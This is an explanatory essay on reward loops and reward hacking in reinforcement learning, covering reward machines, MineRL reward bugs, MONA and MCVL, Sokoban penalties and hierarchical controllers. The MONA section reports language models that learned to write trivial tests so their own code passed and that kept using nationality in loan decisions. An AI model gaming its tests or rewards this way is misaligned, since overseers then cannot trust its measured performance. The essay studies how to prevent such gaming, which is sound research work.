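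The agent needs that memory as well. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor with one target at each end. It should go left, collect the first target, come back through the middle and continue to the right. But if its policy depends only on its position and sends it left from the middle, it will turn left again when it comes back. To collect both targets reliably, the agent needs a policy that also depends on which one it has already collected.

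*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides this memory with a small automaton called a reward machine. The machine has a finite number of states and begins in a fixed one. After each step the agent takes, a labelling function lists the relevant events that just occurred, such as reaching a checkpoint. These events and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward. The agent chooses its actions based on both its situation in the environment and the machine's state. The reward depends only on this combined state and the agent's latest step, so standard learning methods apply.

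Their running example is a robot that fetches coffee in an office. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward for visiting the office. Picking up coffee moves it to another state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. If the robot steps on a decoration and breaks it, the run ends without a reward. The reward for visiting the office thus depends on whether the robot has the coffee.

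For a race with three checkpoints, A, B and C, the machine needs three states and an end. Each cell in the table below gives the reward for reaching a checkpoint and what the machine does next.

| Machine state | Reached so far | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | None | 1, go to u₁ | 0, stay | 0, stay |
| u₁ | A | 0, stay | 1, go to u₂ | 0, stay |
| u₂ | A and B | 0, stay | 0, stay | 1, end |

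Suppose the boat reaches A, turns round and crosses A again, then goes to B, returns to A and reaches C. The first visit to A earns 1 and moves the machine to u₁. In u₁, visiting A earns nothing and leaves the machine's state unchanged, so the second visit has no effect. B earns 1 and moves the machine to u₂, the third visit to A earns nothing, and C earns 1 and ends the run. The total is 3, the same as for the direct route. With a discount factor below 1, the detours reduce the total.

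For a race of many laps, C should return the machine to u₀ instead of ending the run, so that each checkpoint gives its reward once per lap. The same construction fixes the grid, with one machine state for each of the four arrow tiles. Sailing clockwise still earns 50 over 100 steps, but stepping back and forth collects a single reward of 3 and penalties of 100, for a total of −97. Rewarding each tile only once, without the reset, would also stop the back-and-forth movement, but the boat would get no reward for continuing after the fourth arrow tile.

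If the checkpoints can be visited in any order, the number of states a reward machine needs grows quickly. A fixed order of n checkpoints needs n + 1 states, counting the end, while any order needs one for every combination of visited checkpoints, or 2ⁿ. Some rewards cannot be expressed by any reward machine. A machine can reward the first ten visits to a place by using a separate state for each count, but it cannot keep an unlimited tally, because its number of states is finite.

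More machine states also give the agent more to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues make up for this by using each step several times. When the boat passes B while the machine is in u₀, it earns nothing. But the designer knows the machine's rules and can work out that the same move in u₁ would have earned 1 and led to u₂. The learning method receives this invented experience along with the real one, so the boat starts learning to reach B before it has ever reached A. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table still arrives at an optimal policy this way, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

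### Two ways to pay for a diamond

MineRL is a software package for training agents in the game Minecraft. It includes two versions of the same task, one of which gives each reward only once. The agent starts in a random place with no items and has to obtain a diamond. To do this, it must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better one, and smelt iron for a third. The *General Information* page of MineRL's documentation lists the following rewards for both versions.

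| Item | Reward | Item | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | Furnace | 32 |
| Planks | 2 | Stone pickaxe | 32 |
| Stick | 4 | Iron ore | 64 |
| Crafting table | 4 | Iron ingot | 128 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Iron pickaxe | 256 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | Diamond | 1,024 |

ObtainDiamond rewards the agent "only once per item", while ObtainDiamondDense rewards it every time it obtains one. An agent in ObtainDiamond can earn at most 1,571, nearly two thirds of it from the diamond. In ObtainDiamondDense, 64 blocks of cobblestone earn as much as the diamond, and 99 earn more than obtaining every item on the list once. An agent with a wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone without looking for iron. It does not even need new stone, because it can also place cobblestone back in the world. If the environment follows its documented rule exactly, the agent can place one block and mine it repeatedly, earning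 16 each time.

One reason to use repeated rewards in training is that they give the agent more feedback early on. But the organisers of the MineRL competition warn entrants that they will test agents only on versions with sparse rewards, where an agent trained to gather cobblestone would do badly. For a navigation task, the MineRL package instead offers a reward that the agent gains by making progress and loses by retreating.

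The rule that each item is rewarded only once did not always work as documented. In the competition forum thread *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, an entrant noticed that scores such as 152 and 160 were impossible for a single run under this rule. Every successful run starts with a log worth 1, and all the other rewards are even, so the total must be odd. Another entrant found that the local test script rewarded every crafted item in ObtainDiamond but rewarded each item only once in the Dense version, the reverse of the documentation. An organiser replied that the rewards should be one-time only, acknowledged that the live scores were double what they should be, and promised to rerun the submissions after checking for extra rewards.

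In another thread, *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, entrants again reported repeated and doubled rewards, and someone replied that repeated rewards were a bug. lugi7, in *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf*, could find no difference between two encoded versions of the tasks. These threads do not describe an agent that learned to exploit the faulty rewards. Still, anyone who trained an agent on the faulty version was using a repeatable reward that they believed would be given only once. Running a scripted agent that obtains the same item twice would reveal the error before training.

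### After the reward has been paid

Once an agent has received a one-time reward for a subtask, it has no reason to keep the subtask done. Suppose a household robot earns 1 the first time it shuts a window and 1 the first time it sweeps the floor. If it shuts the window, opens it again to sweep the dust outside and leaves it open, it still earns the full 2. The one-time rule keeps the robot from earning more by opening and shutting the window repeatedly, but it doesn't penalize leaving the window open at the end.

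The Minecraft task partly avoids this weakness because the agent needs most of the items later. It can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, so if it threw the pickaxe away first, it would miss the largest reward. Losing the pickaxe after that doesn't reduce its reward. This is harmless for a tool, but a window or a safety catch may need to stay shut.

A reward machine can also represent lost progress. It could have one state for an open window and one for a shut window, with a reward of 1 when the robot shuts it and a penalty of 1 when the robot opens it. Without discounting, repeated opening and shutting would then earn nothing, and the robot would keep its point only if it left the window shut. This penalizes lost progress, as in the bicycle example. It requires an event detector that registers when the window opens, while the rule that rewards only the first shutting needs one that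 registers only that shutting.

### Training on one step at a time

All these remedies require the designer to know which reward the agent can collect repeatedly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method for cases in which nobody recognises the exploit. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves the faulty reward in place but shortens the horizon over which the agent is trained to maximise reward.

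On the grid, stepping back off an arrow tile costs 1. An agent does it only because it can then enter the tile again for a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the backward step credit for that later reward. MONA removes this credit by training each action only on

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action is for the rest of the task. The effect on training is the same as a discount factor of zero. The overseer makes the estimate without looking at what the action later led to.

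Suppose one of the four arrow tiles gives a reward of 5 instead of 3. Going back and forth over it earns 150 over 100 steps, while sailing laps earns about 75. An overseer who wants laps adds 0.1 for every clockwise step. Under ordinary training this changes little, since going back and forth now earns 155 and sailing laps about 85. Under MONA, the boat compares only the immediate reward and approval for its two possible moves. On the 5-point tile, both moves have a reward of −1, but the clockwise move also earns 0.1 in approval, so the boat moves clockwise. At each corner, it moves clockwise again for the immediate reward on the next arrow tile. The small approval is enough because the backward step no longer gets any credit for the 5 that would follow it.

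Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this for the incentives that training creates. When choosing an action, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to influence all of them. Because the MONA agent still has an incentive to influence approval, it may still learn to mislead the overseer about a single action.

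The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in each. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. In another setting, a language model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then make decisions based on the summaries. The decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary training, but not after training with MONA.

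The third setting was a grid on which an agent could set up an undetected second reward for a task that should be rewarded only once. The researchers varied the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent did the intended task. With long horizons, it learned to set up the second reward. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, a one-step horizon worked less reliably, but a somewhat longer one still produced the intended behaviour without the exploit.

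These results depend on approval that does not use the outcome. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the task, and the reward hacking came back. The method also assumes that the steps are small enough for an overseer to judge each one in advance. It does not help when a single action is enough to exploit the reward. If a target has reappeared directly in front of the racing boat, hitting it earns points immediately, so the overseer's disapproval has to outweigh those points to deter the boat.

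MONA also reduces performance, because an agent cannot learn a long plan whose steps look useless to the overseer, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommend better monitoring for those instead. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### Rejecting experience that leads to worse behaviour

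Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, also leave the reward unchanged but filter what the agent learns from. Their method, MCVL, works with agents that store their experience and train on samples of it. The agent first learns a model of the reward and an estimate of future returns from a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking.

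When a new experience arrives, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one for a fixed number of updates on the stored experience alone and the other for the same number on the stored experience plus the new one. It then lets both resulting policies act for n steps from the same kinds of starting state and scores each run by

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂

where r̂ₜ is the reward that the learned model predicts at step t, and Q̂ is the estimated return from then on. The agent keeps the new experience only if it does not lower the average score. To save computing time, MCVL skips the comparison when the observed reward is close to the predicted one.

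One test of MCVL shows how it can stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. The agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and the designer wants it to move the box up. A cell at the bottom of the grid gives a reward of 5 that has nothing to do with this task. The agent can get the most reward by repeatedly triggering this cell and moving the box down. Its initial experience comes from a version without this reward, so its reward model does not predict the 5. A policy that goes for the cell therefore scores badly, and MCVL discards the experience that would have led to that policy.

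MCVL depends on accurate scores, and nothing guarantees that they are accurate. If each score is within ε of the policy's true return, the errors can reverse the ranking of two policies only when their true returns differ by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε compared with training without it.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grids and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each. The standard learning methods hacked the reward in all seven tasks, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. For the robots, random movements were enough for the initial experience because they rarely triggered the exploit. On the grids, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so the researchers had to collect the initial experience in versions without the exploits, which a designer can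 build only after finding them. In most of the tests, MCVL also tried out the two policies using the true rules of the environment, which a robot outside a simulation would have to learn.

The boat race was not among the seven tasks, and the method would probably not solve it. In the box task, the extra reward contradicts what the agent has learned about the reward function. But in the boat race, the arrow tiles give exactly the reward that an accurate reward model predicts, whether the boat is on its first lap or has just stepped back. Sailing the course and moving back and forth would therefore receive the same score, and MCVL accepts any experience that leaves the score unchanged.

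## Sokoban boxes pushed on and off their targets

OpenAI discovered the racing boat's loop after training, but DeepMind researchers anticipated a loop in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. To discourage the agent from repeatedly pushing a box on and off its target, they included a penalty in the reward. If such a penalty is too small, the loop still earns reward, and if it is too large, the agent may avoid moves that the puzzle requires.

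### The puzzle and its reward

The player walks around a small walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one tile if the tile on the far side is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target.

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. A program generated a new level for each run, so the agents could not memorise solutions. Random moves almost never solve such a level, so the researchers split the reward:

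| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| The agent pushes a box onto a target | +1 |
| The agent pushes a box off a target | −1 |
| All boxes are on targets, which ends the level | +10 |

The −1 penalty is meant to prevent an "artificial reward loop", in which an agent repeatedly pushes the same box off its target and back on. It was a precaution, since Weber and colleagues describe no agent that had learned the loop and did not train one without the penalty for comparison.

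Their experiments were about planning. An ordinary agent solved fewer than 60 per cent of levels after a billion training steps, and a larger version reached 70 per cent. An agent that could also predict the screens following each possible move solved 85 per cent when it looked five steps ahead and over 90 per cent with fifteen. Guez, Mirza and colleagues reached 99 per cent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), using a recurrent network with no built-in planning. When they reran the 2017 design with fifteen steps of lookahead, it solved 84 per cent.

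Later environments kept similar rewards. *gym sokoban*, an open-source version of the game, uses the same four values. MiniHack's *Boxoban*, a variant with boulders and fountains, gives a reward of 0.1 for each boulder moved onto a goal, a penalty of 0.1 for moving one off, and a reward of 1 for completing the level.

### What one cycle earns

Let β be the charge for pushing a box off its target, so that Weber and colleagues chose β = 1. Suppose a box is on its target, with open floor all round, and the agent stands to its left. The agent steps right and pushes the box off. It now stands on the target and has to get to the other side of the box, which takes four steps: up, right, right and down. A step to the left then pushes the box back. The whole cycle takes six steps and earns

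1 − β − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4 − β

With no penalty (β = 0), each cycle earns a net reward of 0.4. The agent breaks even at β = 0.4 and loses 0.6 per cycle at β = 1. Where walls force a longer route, a cycle of L steps earns 1 − β − 0.1L, so without the penalty any cycle shorter than ten steps earns a positive net reward.

The break-even charge β depends on the step penalty. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a lower penalty of 0.01 per step. Six steps then subtract 0.06 from the reward, so β has to exceed 0.94 to stop the cycle. A designer who had tuned β to 0.5 under the old step penalty would have reopened the loop by lowering the penalty.

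### Finishing late, or never

The best agents of 2017 needed about 50 steps per level. At that pace, a solution earns 4 for the boxes and 10 for the level and loses 5 in step penalties, for a return of 9. Weber and colleagues stopped each level after 120 steps. If β were 0 and the run really ended there, the agent could spend 60 of the 70 spare steps on ten cycles and raise its return to 13.

The agent would still earn more by solving the level. An agent that places one box after 12 steps and then cycles until time runs out completes 18 cycles and earns only 7. The best plan under a strict time limit is therefore to repeat the cycle until just enough time remains to solve the level, and then solve it. The share of levels solved, the main figure in these papers, would not reveal this behaviour.

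Without a limit or discounting, the agent never finishes, since it can always earn another 0.4 first.

Weber and colleagues' limit was not strict in this sense. When time ran out, the agent could add its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so it learned roughly as if the level had continued. That leaves discounting as the only thing that could make an agent finish at β = 0. Suppose γ is 0.99, three boxes are on their targets, and the agent needs n more steps to place the fourth. The two choices are worth

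Finish: 11γⁿ⁻¹ − 10(1 − γⁿ)

Cycle forever: γ⁵/(1 − γ⁶) − 10 ≈ 6.25

Finishing is worth more than cycling forever if the last box takes 26 steps or fewer, and worth less if it takes longer. Cycling for a while and then finishing never beats both, because if one cycle is better than finishing now, another cycle will be better after that. An agent trained this way could solve easy levels promptly and never complete the hard ones, and a researcher might mistake this for a lack of skill.

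### A charge equal to the reward

At β = 1, the box reward at each step is Nₜ₊₁ − Nₜ, where Nₜ is the number of boxes on targets at step t. Without discounting, the box rewards over a run add up to the final number of boxes on targets minus the initial number, as with any potential-based reward. Pushing a box off a target and back on therefore adds nothing to the total, however many times the agent does it.

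The rewards and penalties for pushing boxes on and off targets leave out the discount factor, so a discounting agent gains slightly from keeping boxes on targets. With γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.01 per box per step, or 0.03 per step with three boxes in place, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for each step.

Weber and colleagues state that solving the level is always optimal under their reward. With γ = 0.99, this is true for any of their levels that the agent can solve within 120 steps. An agent that never solves the level earns at most 3 for boxes and loses 10 in discounted step penalties, so its return is at most −7. An agent that solves the level on the last step gets at least −2.8.

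### Boxes that have to leave their targets

Raising the penalty from 1, which stops the loop, to 5 isn't necessarily safer, because some levels can't be solved without pushing a box off a target. For example, a dead-end corridor one tile wide might have a target at its mouth, another at its far end and a plain tile between them. A box bound for the far target has to cross the near one, so the agent gains 1, loses β and gains 1 again.

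Suppose the agent has pushed the first box onto the near target and could stop there. If it goes on, it pays β, earns 1 at the far end, and then has to fetch the second box, which earns 11 including the reward for the level. Let p be its chance of managing that. Leaving out the step penalties, which it also pays for standing still, going on is worth 1 − β + 11p. The agent should therefore go on only if

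p > (β − 1)/11

| β | One cycle, step costs 0.1 | One cycle, step costs 0.01 | Chance of success needed to cross the near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.94 | None |
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.54 | None |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.06 | None |
| 5 | −4.6 | −4.06 | 36% |
| 10 | −9.6 | −9.06 | 82% |

Above β = 12, even an agent certain to solve the level would earn more by leaving the first box where it is. At β = 5, a skilled agent would push the box across the near target, but an untrained one rarely solves a level, so it learns not to push boxes off targets. It then gets little of the practice that would have raised p.

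A penalty of β = 1 is thus the smallest that removes any gain from pushing a box on and off its target repeatedly, whatever the step penalty, and the largest that adds no net penalty when a box crosses a target. In some levels, though, even β = 1 puts a point at risk, because the agent has to push a box off its target onto open floor and may not get it back.

In Griddly's *Sokoban* variant, a box cannot move once it reaches a target. This stops agents from pushing a box on and off a target to collect repeated rewards, but it makes the corridor level impossible because the first box gets stuck at the entrance.

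### The Sussman anomaly

Planning researchers met the same difficulty in the early 1970s, when many planning programs split a goal into subgoals and worked out a complete plan for one before turning to the next. Gerald Sussman described a three-block problem on which this method fails.

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The program may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which gives two subgoals.

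If the program starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. A is now on top of B, so the program has to take it off again before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B on C in a single move, but C is still on A, so it has to take B off again to free A. The shortest solution works on both subgoals at once. It moves C to the table, which completes neither subgoal, then puts B on C and A on B.

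The Sokoban reward can be applied to the blocks, with 1 for each completed subgoal, a penalty of β for each one undone, 10 for completing the tower and −0.1 per move.

| Plan | Moves | Return | At β = 0 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to table, B on C, A on B | 3 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| "A on B" first, then undo it | 5 | 12.5 − β | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| "B on C" first, then undo it | 5 | 12.5 − β | 12.5 | 11.5 |

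Without a penalty for pushing a box off its target, the two clumsy plans earn more reward than the direct plan because they complete one subgoal twice. A penalty above 0.8 puts the direct plan ahead. But the penalty also applies when an agent that has already put A on B corrects its mistake. Recovering is then worth 11.7 − β, so a high penalty makes an agent whose estimated chance of finishing is low more likely to stop with one subgoal done.

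*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites Richard Korf's 1987 definition of serializable subgoals, which can be put in an order that always lets the planner solve each one without violating an earlier one. The paper adds that the right order may not be enough, because how the planner achieves each subgoal also matters. In the blocks example, "B on C" is the right subgoal to complete first, but only if C is already on the table.

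Some systems build the order of moves into the reward. *Task Planning for Object Rearrangement in Multi-room Environments* (2024) trains a planner to tidy objects in a simulated home. When one object occupies another's place, the reward prioritizes moving the occupier and penalizes the planner for picking the other object before the place is free. This avoids the false start, but if two objects occupy each other's places, no order is enough, and one of them has to be moved to a temporary spot.

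### Paying for distance to the whole solution

The box rewards track the number of finished subgoals, which can fall even as the agent gets closer to solving the puzzle. A potential based on the remaining distance to a full solution avoids this problem. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, kept the rewards of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing it off, and added such a potential. They used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the number of steps still needed from each state, and gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step by which that number fell.

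In the corridor, pushing the first box off the near target brings the agent one step closer to the solution. The agent loses 1 for moving the box off its target and gains 1 for reducing the distance, so the net reward for the push is just the ordinary step penalty. In the blocks example, putting B on C too early earns 1 for the subgoal but loses 1 because it raises the remaining distance from three moves to four.

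With the extra distance reward, agents learned about four times as fast on 100 levels with one box. On levels with two or three boxes, agents without it solved only about a fifth, while agents with it learned to solve the levels within 50,000 steps. Yang, Preuss and Plaat trained and tested the agents on the same levels, so the experiment does not show that they could solve new ones.

Some Sokoban states also have no solution, so their distance to one is undefined. When the agent moves from a solvable state with distance d into an unsolvable one, it receives a penalty of d + 1, and after that it receives only the original reward. This penalty does not come from a potential, since it depends on the state the agent has just left and is smaller for a mistake close to the solution than for one far from it. It can't create a loop, because an unsolvable level stays unsolvable.

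The method needs a program that can already solve the level. Yang, Preuss and Plaat acknowledge that A* takes too long on harder levels, which are also where an agent most needs guidance.

### Several objectives with unequal weights

In Sokoban, every box is worth the same reward. When reward components have different weights, applying the same penalty to all of them may prevent some reward loops but not others.

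At the end of a loop, every objective is back where it began, so whatever it gained along the way it has also lost. Let gᵢ be the amount that objective i gains and loses, wᵢ the reward per unit gained, cᵢ the charge per unit lost, and k the step penalties for the loop. The loop pays if

Σ (wᵢ − cᵢ)gᵢ > k

Suppose pushing a red box onto a target earns 3, pushing a blue box onto it earns 1, and there is only one target. Replacing blue with red earns 3 minus the penalty for pushing blue off. Switching back earns 1 minus the penalty for pushing red off.

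| Charge | Blue replaced by red | Red replaced by blue | Both, before step penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 for either box | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 for either box | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 for red, 1 for blue | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With a charge of 2 for either box, changing back and forth earns nothing, but the agent can still gain reward by leaving the blue box alone and pushing the red one off and on. Each cycle earns 3 − 2 = 1 before step penalties, or 0.4 after the penalties for six steps. Only the last row, where each charge equals that box's own weight, prevents both loops.

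Even then, replacing blue with red earns 2. The agent can collect that reward only once, so this isn't a cycle. The designer chose this trade-off by making red worth three times as much as blue, and no penalty for undoing will correct it if blue is the box that matters.

When a controller rewards only the subtask the agent is working on, all the other penalties in the sum are zero, so the agent can undo one subtask without penalty while it earns the reward for another.

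### Rewards with and without the charge

Recent work on language models often simplifies Sokoban enough to avoid this problem. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for solving a level and 0 otherwise, so a model can't collect reward by repeatedly pushing a box on and off its target. A language model can learn from such a sparse reward because each level has one box and can be solved in at most eight moves.

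*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 for each box on a target and 10 for completing the level, and lists no penalty for pushing a box off. This is safe only because its levels also have one box, so placing it ends the level. The reward does encourage delay, because the model receives 0.5 in every turn for well-formed output and loses only 0.1 for each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved. Each turn has at most three steps, so spreading a solution over an extra turn gains at least 0.2. The reward for completing the level is far larger, so this would affect only a model that already solves levels reliably.

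*Stronger-MAS* (2025) rewards a team of language models at every turn with the share of boxes on targets, whether or not anything has changed. Pushing a box off its target lowers the reward until the box returns, so pushing it off and back on loses reward. But if solving the level ends the run, a team with three of four boxes in place receives 0.75 per turn for waiting and 1 for finishing. Two turns of waiting earn more than finishing, so the team does best to finish on the last possible turn.

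The reward in *Galactic* (2023), a fast simulator for training robots to move household objects, has no penalty for letting go of an object. It gives 10 for success and 5 whenever the robot has just picked up the object. It also rewards moving the arm towards the object and the object towards its goal, and subtracts this reward if the distance grows again. Dropping the object and picking it up again therefore earns about 5, and doing so twice earns as much as completing the task.

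An agent may also learn a loop that doesn't increase its total reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents on a grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent also had three "needs", numbers that grew at every step. Seeing something new lowered one, picking up an object lowered another, and opening or closing a door lowered the third. Besides the reward for the goal, the agent received any fall in the sum of the needs' squares as a reward and any rise as a penalty. Picking up an object could therefore only return reward the agent had already lost as that need grew, much as with β = 1 in Sokoban.

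Some agents nevertheless learned to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up, while their other two needs rose to the maximum. Metoyer ran nine of these agents on 200 layouts. Their average discounted return was −0.94, and the best of the 1,749 runs that missed the goal reached −0.54. Every layout had a route to the goal with a return of at least 0.97.

Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments, and the behaviour did not always appear. It was more common when the needs grew faster, it depended on how the learning algorithm rescaled its estimates, and in a second task it was only temporary. Still, a designer can calculate β to find which loops an ideal agent would avoid, but these agents settled into a loop that was worse for them than doing the task.

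## A hierarchical controller that pays only the active subtask

The Sokoban penalty for pushing a box off its target works because it applies at every step. A hierarchical controller can accidentally disable such penalties because it rewards the agent only for the current subtask, so the agent loses no reward for undoing an earlier one. Two subtasks that undo each other then form a reward cycle, even if each subtask's reward is sensible on its own.

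### A manager and a worker

Researchers often call the high-level controller of a hierarchical agent the manager, the low-level policy the worker, and the subtask that the manager picks a subgoal. In the common arrangement, as Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the manager picks a new subgoal every k steps and collects the reward of the task itself. The worker's reward for reaching the subgoal is

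r_w(s, g, s′)

where s and s′ are the states before and after its action and g is the current subgoal. Earlier subgoals do not appear in this formula.

The split makes both jobs easier because the manager decides only once every k steps and the worker gets feedback long before the whole task succeeds or fails.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version in 1993, called feudal reinforcement learning. A manager rewards the worker below it for carrying out an order, whether or not the order helps with the larger goal. A worker that disobeys gets no reward, even if disobeying achieves the larger goal. This lets workers learn to carry out orders while the managers are still giving bad ones. It also means that a worker sent to fetch a chair loses no reward for knocking over a lamp that another worker has just put in place.

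MAXQ, a method from 2000 (Dietterich, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*; the online copy is dated 2008), separates the worker's reward from the manager's more carefully. The designer divides the task into subtasks and gives each one a termination test, a list of permitted actions and a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward gives the subtask's policy a number for each state in which the subtask can end, indicating how desirable that ending is.

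Dietterich explains the method with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them. Each action costs 1, and the delivery earns 20. In his example the taxi needs two actions to collect the passenger and eight more to deliver them. The top level rates the subtask "Get the passenger" by adding what the subtask itself earns, V, to what the taxi will earn after completing it, C:

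Q(Root, s, Get) = V(Get, s) + C(Root, s, Get) = −2 + 12 = 10

Pseudo-rewards do not enter this sum. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the MAXQ learning algorithm keeps two estimates for each subtask, one that includes the pseudo-reward and is used to train the subtask's own policy, and another that excludes it and gives the subtask's value in real reward. A MAXQ manager therefore cannot accumulate pseudo-reward by calling the same subtask repeatedly, because only the real reward from each call counts toward its value.

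### Two doors

Giving each subtask its own reward does not guarantee a good overall policy. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of any policy that the division into subtasks permits. His weaker standard, recursive optimality, requires only that each subtask's policy be the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ learns recursively optimal policies.

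His example is a robot that starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. The designer defines one subtask for leaving the first room and another for reaching the goal, and sets the pseudo-reward for both doors to 0. The rest of the trip is worth −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door.

Suppose the robot stands three steps from the upper door and one step from the lower. The exit subtask ends sooner at the lower door, so its policy goes there, and the total reward for the whole trip is −7 instead of the −5 it would have been through the upper door. If the designer sets the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, instead of 0 for both, the exit subtask's returns become −5 and −7, and its policy picks the upper door.

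The right pseudo-reward for an ending is thus the value of everything that follows it, which the designer usually doesn't know. Methods that learn these values exist, but Dietterich notes that they require solving the hierarchical problem repeatedly. Another remedy, mentioned in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), is to pass the relevant facts, such as the destination, to the subtask as parameters. The robot can then learn a different way out for each destination, but it can no longer reuse a single exit policy.

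Dietterich also used the doors to show how subtasks can form a loop. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer decides that the second room's subtask succeeds if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. This looks natural because the first room's subtask has almost the same definition. But from most positions in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves the first room by entering the second, then leaves the second by entering the first, and continues forever. Each policy is nevertheless optimal for its own subtask. The manager can't prevent the loop because both subtasks it can choose lead to a door from nearly everywhere. Dietterich fixed the problem by counting only reaching the goal as success in the second room. He adds that he and his colleagues found such mistakes easy to make, and that they can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

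### The shelf

The loop can also increase the agent's reward. Say a household robot has to put some books and a plant on a shelf, but a crate takes up half the space. If the robot moves the crate first, both will fit. Otherwise it has to take down one to put up the other. The controller picks whichever subgoal is incomplete, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for completing it, so it can keep collecting reward by leaving the crate in place and swapping the books and the plant.

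| Round | Active subgoal | On the shelf afterwards | Reward for the active subgoal only | Reward with every loss charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books | Books | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Plant | Plant | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | Books | Books | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4 | Plant | Plant | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 1 |

In general, let xᵢ(n) be 1 if subgoal i is complete at the end of round n and 0 if it isn't, and let gₙ be the active subgoal in that round. If only the active subgoal counts, N rounds of swapping earn

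Σₙ [x_gₙ(n) − x_gₙ(n−1)] = N

This reward already includes a charge for losing the active subgoal, but the charge never applies, because each subgoal comes undone only while the other one is active. If all subgoals count in every round, the sum telescopes, as the Sokoban box rewards do:

Σₙ Σᵢ [xᵢ(n) − xᵢ(n−1)] = Σᵢ xᵢ(N) − Σᵢ xᵢ(0) = 1

A reward for the finished shelf stops the swapping only if that reward is large. Suppose each swap takes 10 steps and γ is 0.99. Swapping forever then has a return of about 9.6. If the robot instead moves the crate first and completes the two subgoals after 30 and 40 steps, the return from both is about 1.4. The reward for the finished shelf would have to exceed 12 to make up the difference.

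Whether an agent learns to swap depends on which policy collects the subgoal rewards. If one policy collects them throughout the run while a fixed rule picks the next subgoal, as in the shelf example, that policy has a direct incentive to swap. If training instead stops counting a worker's rewards when its subtask ends, the worker gains nothing from having to put the books up again later. But it still has no incentive to keep them up, so it removes them if that is quicker than moving the crate.

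A manager that collects only the real reward has no incentive to order swaps. Kreidieh and colleagues changed this for a good reason. In the common arrangement, a manager whose order fails can't tell whether the subgoal was useless or the worker was not yet able to reach it. Their method, CHER, therefore adds a share λ of the worker's return to the manager's:

η′_manager = η_manager + λη_worker

The manager now prefers subgoals that the worker can reach. In a traffic simulation, CHER taught automated cars to leave gaps that stopped waves of congestion. None of the other learning methods improved on the speed of human-driven traffic.

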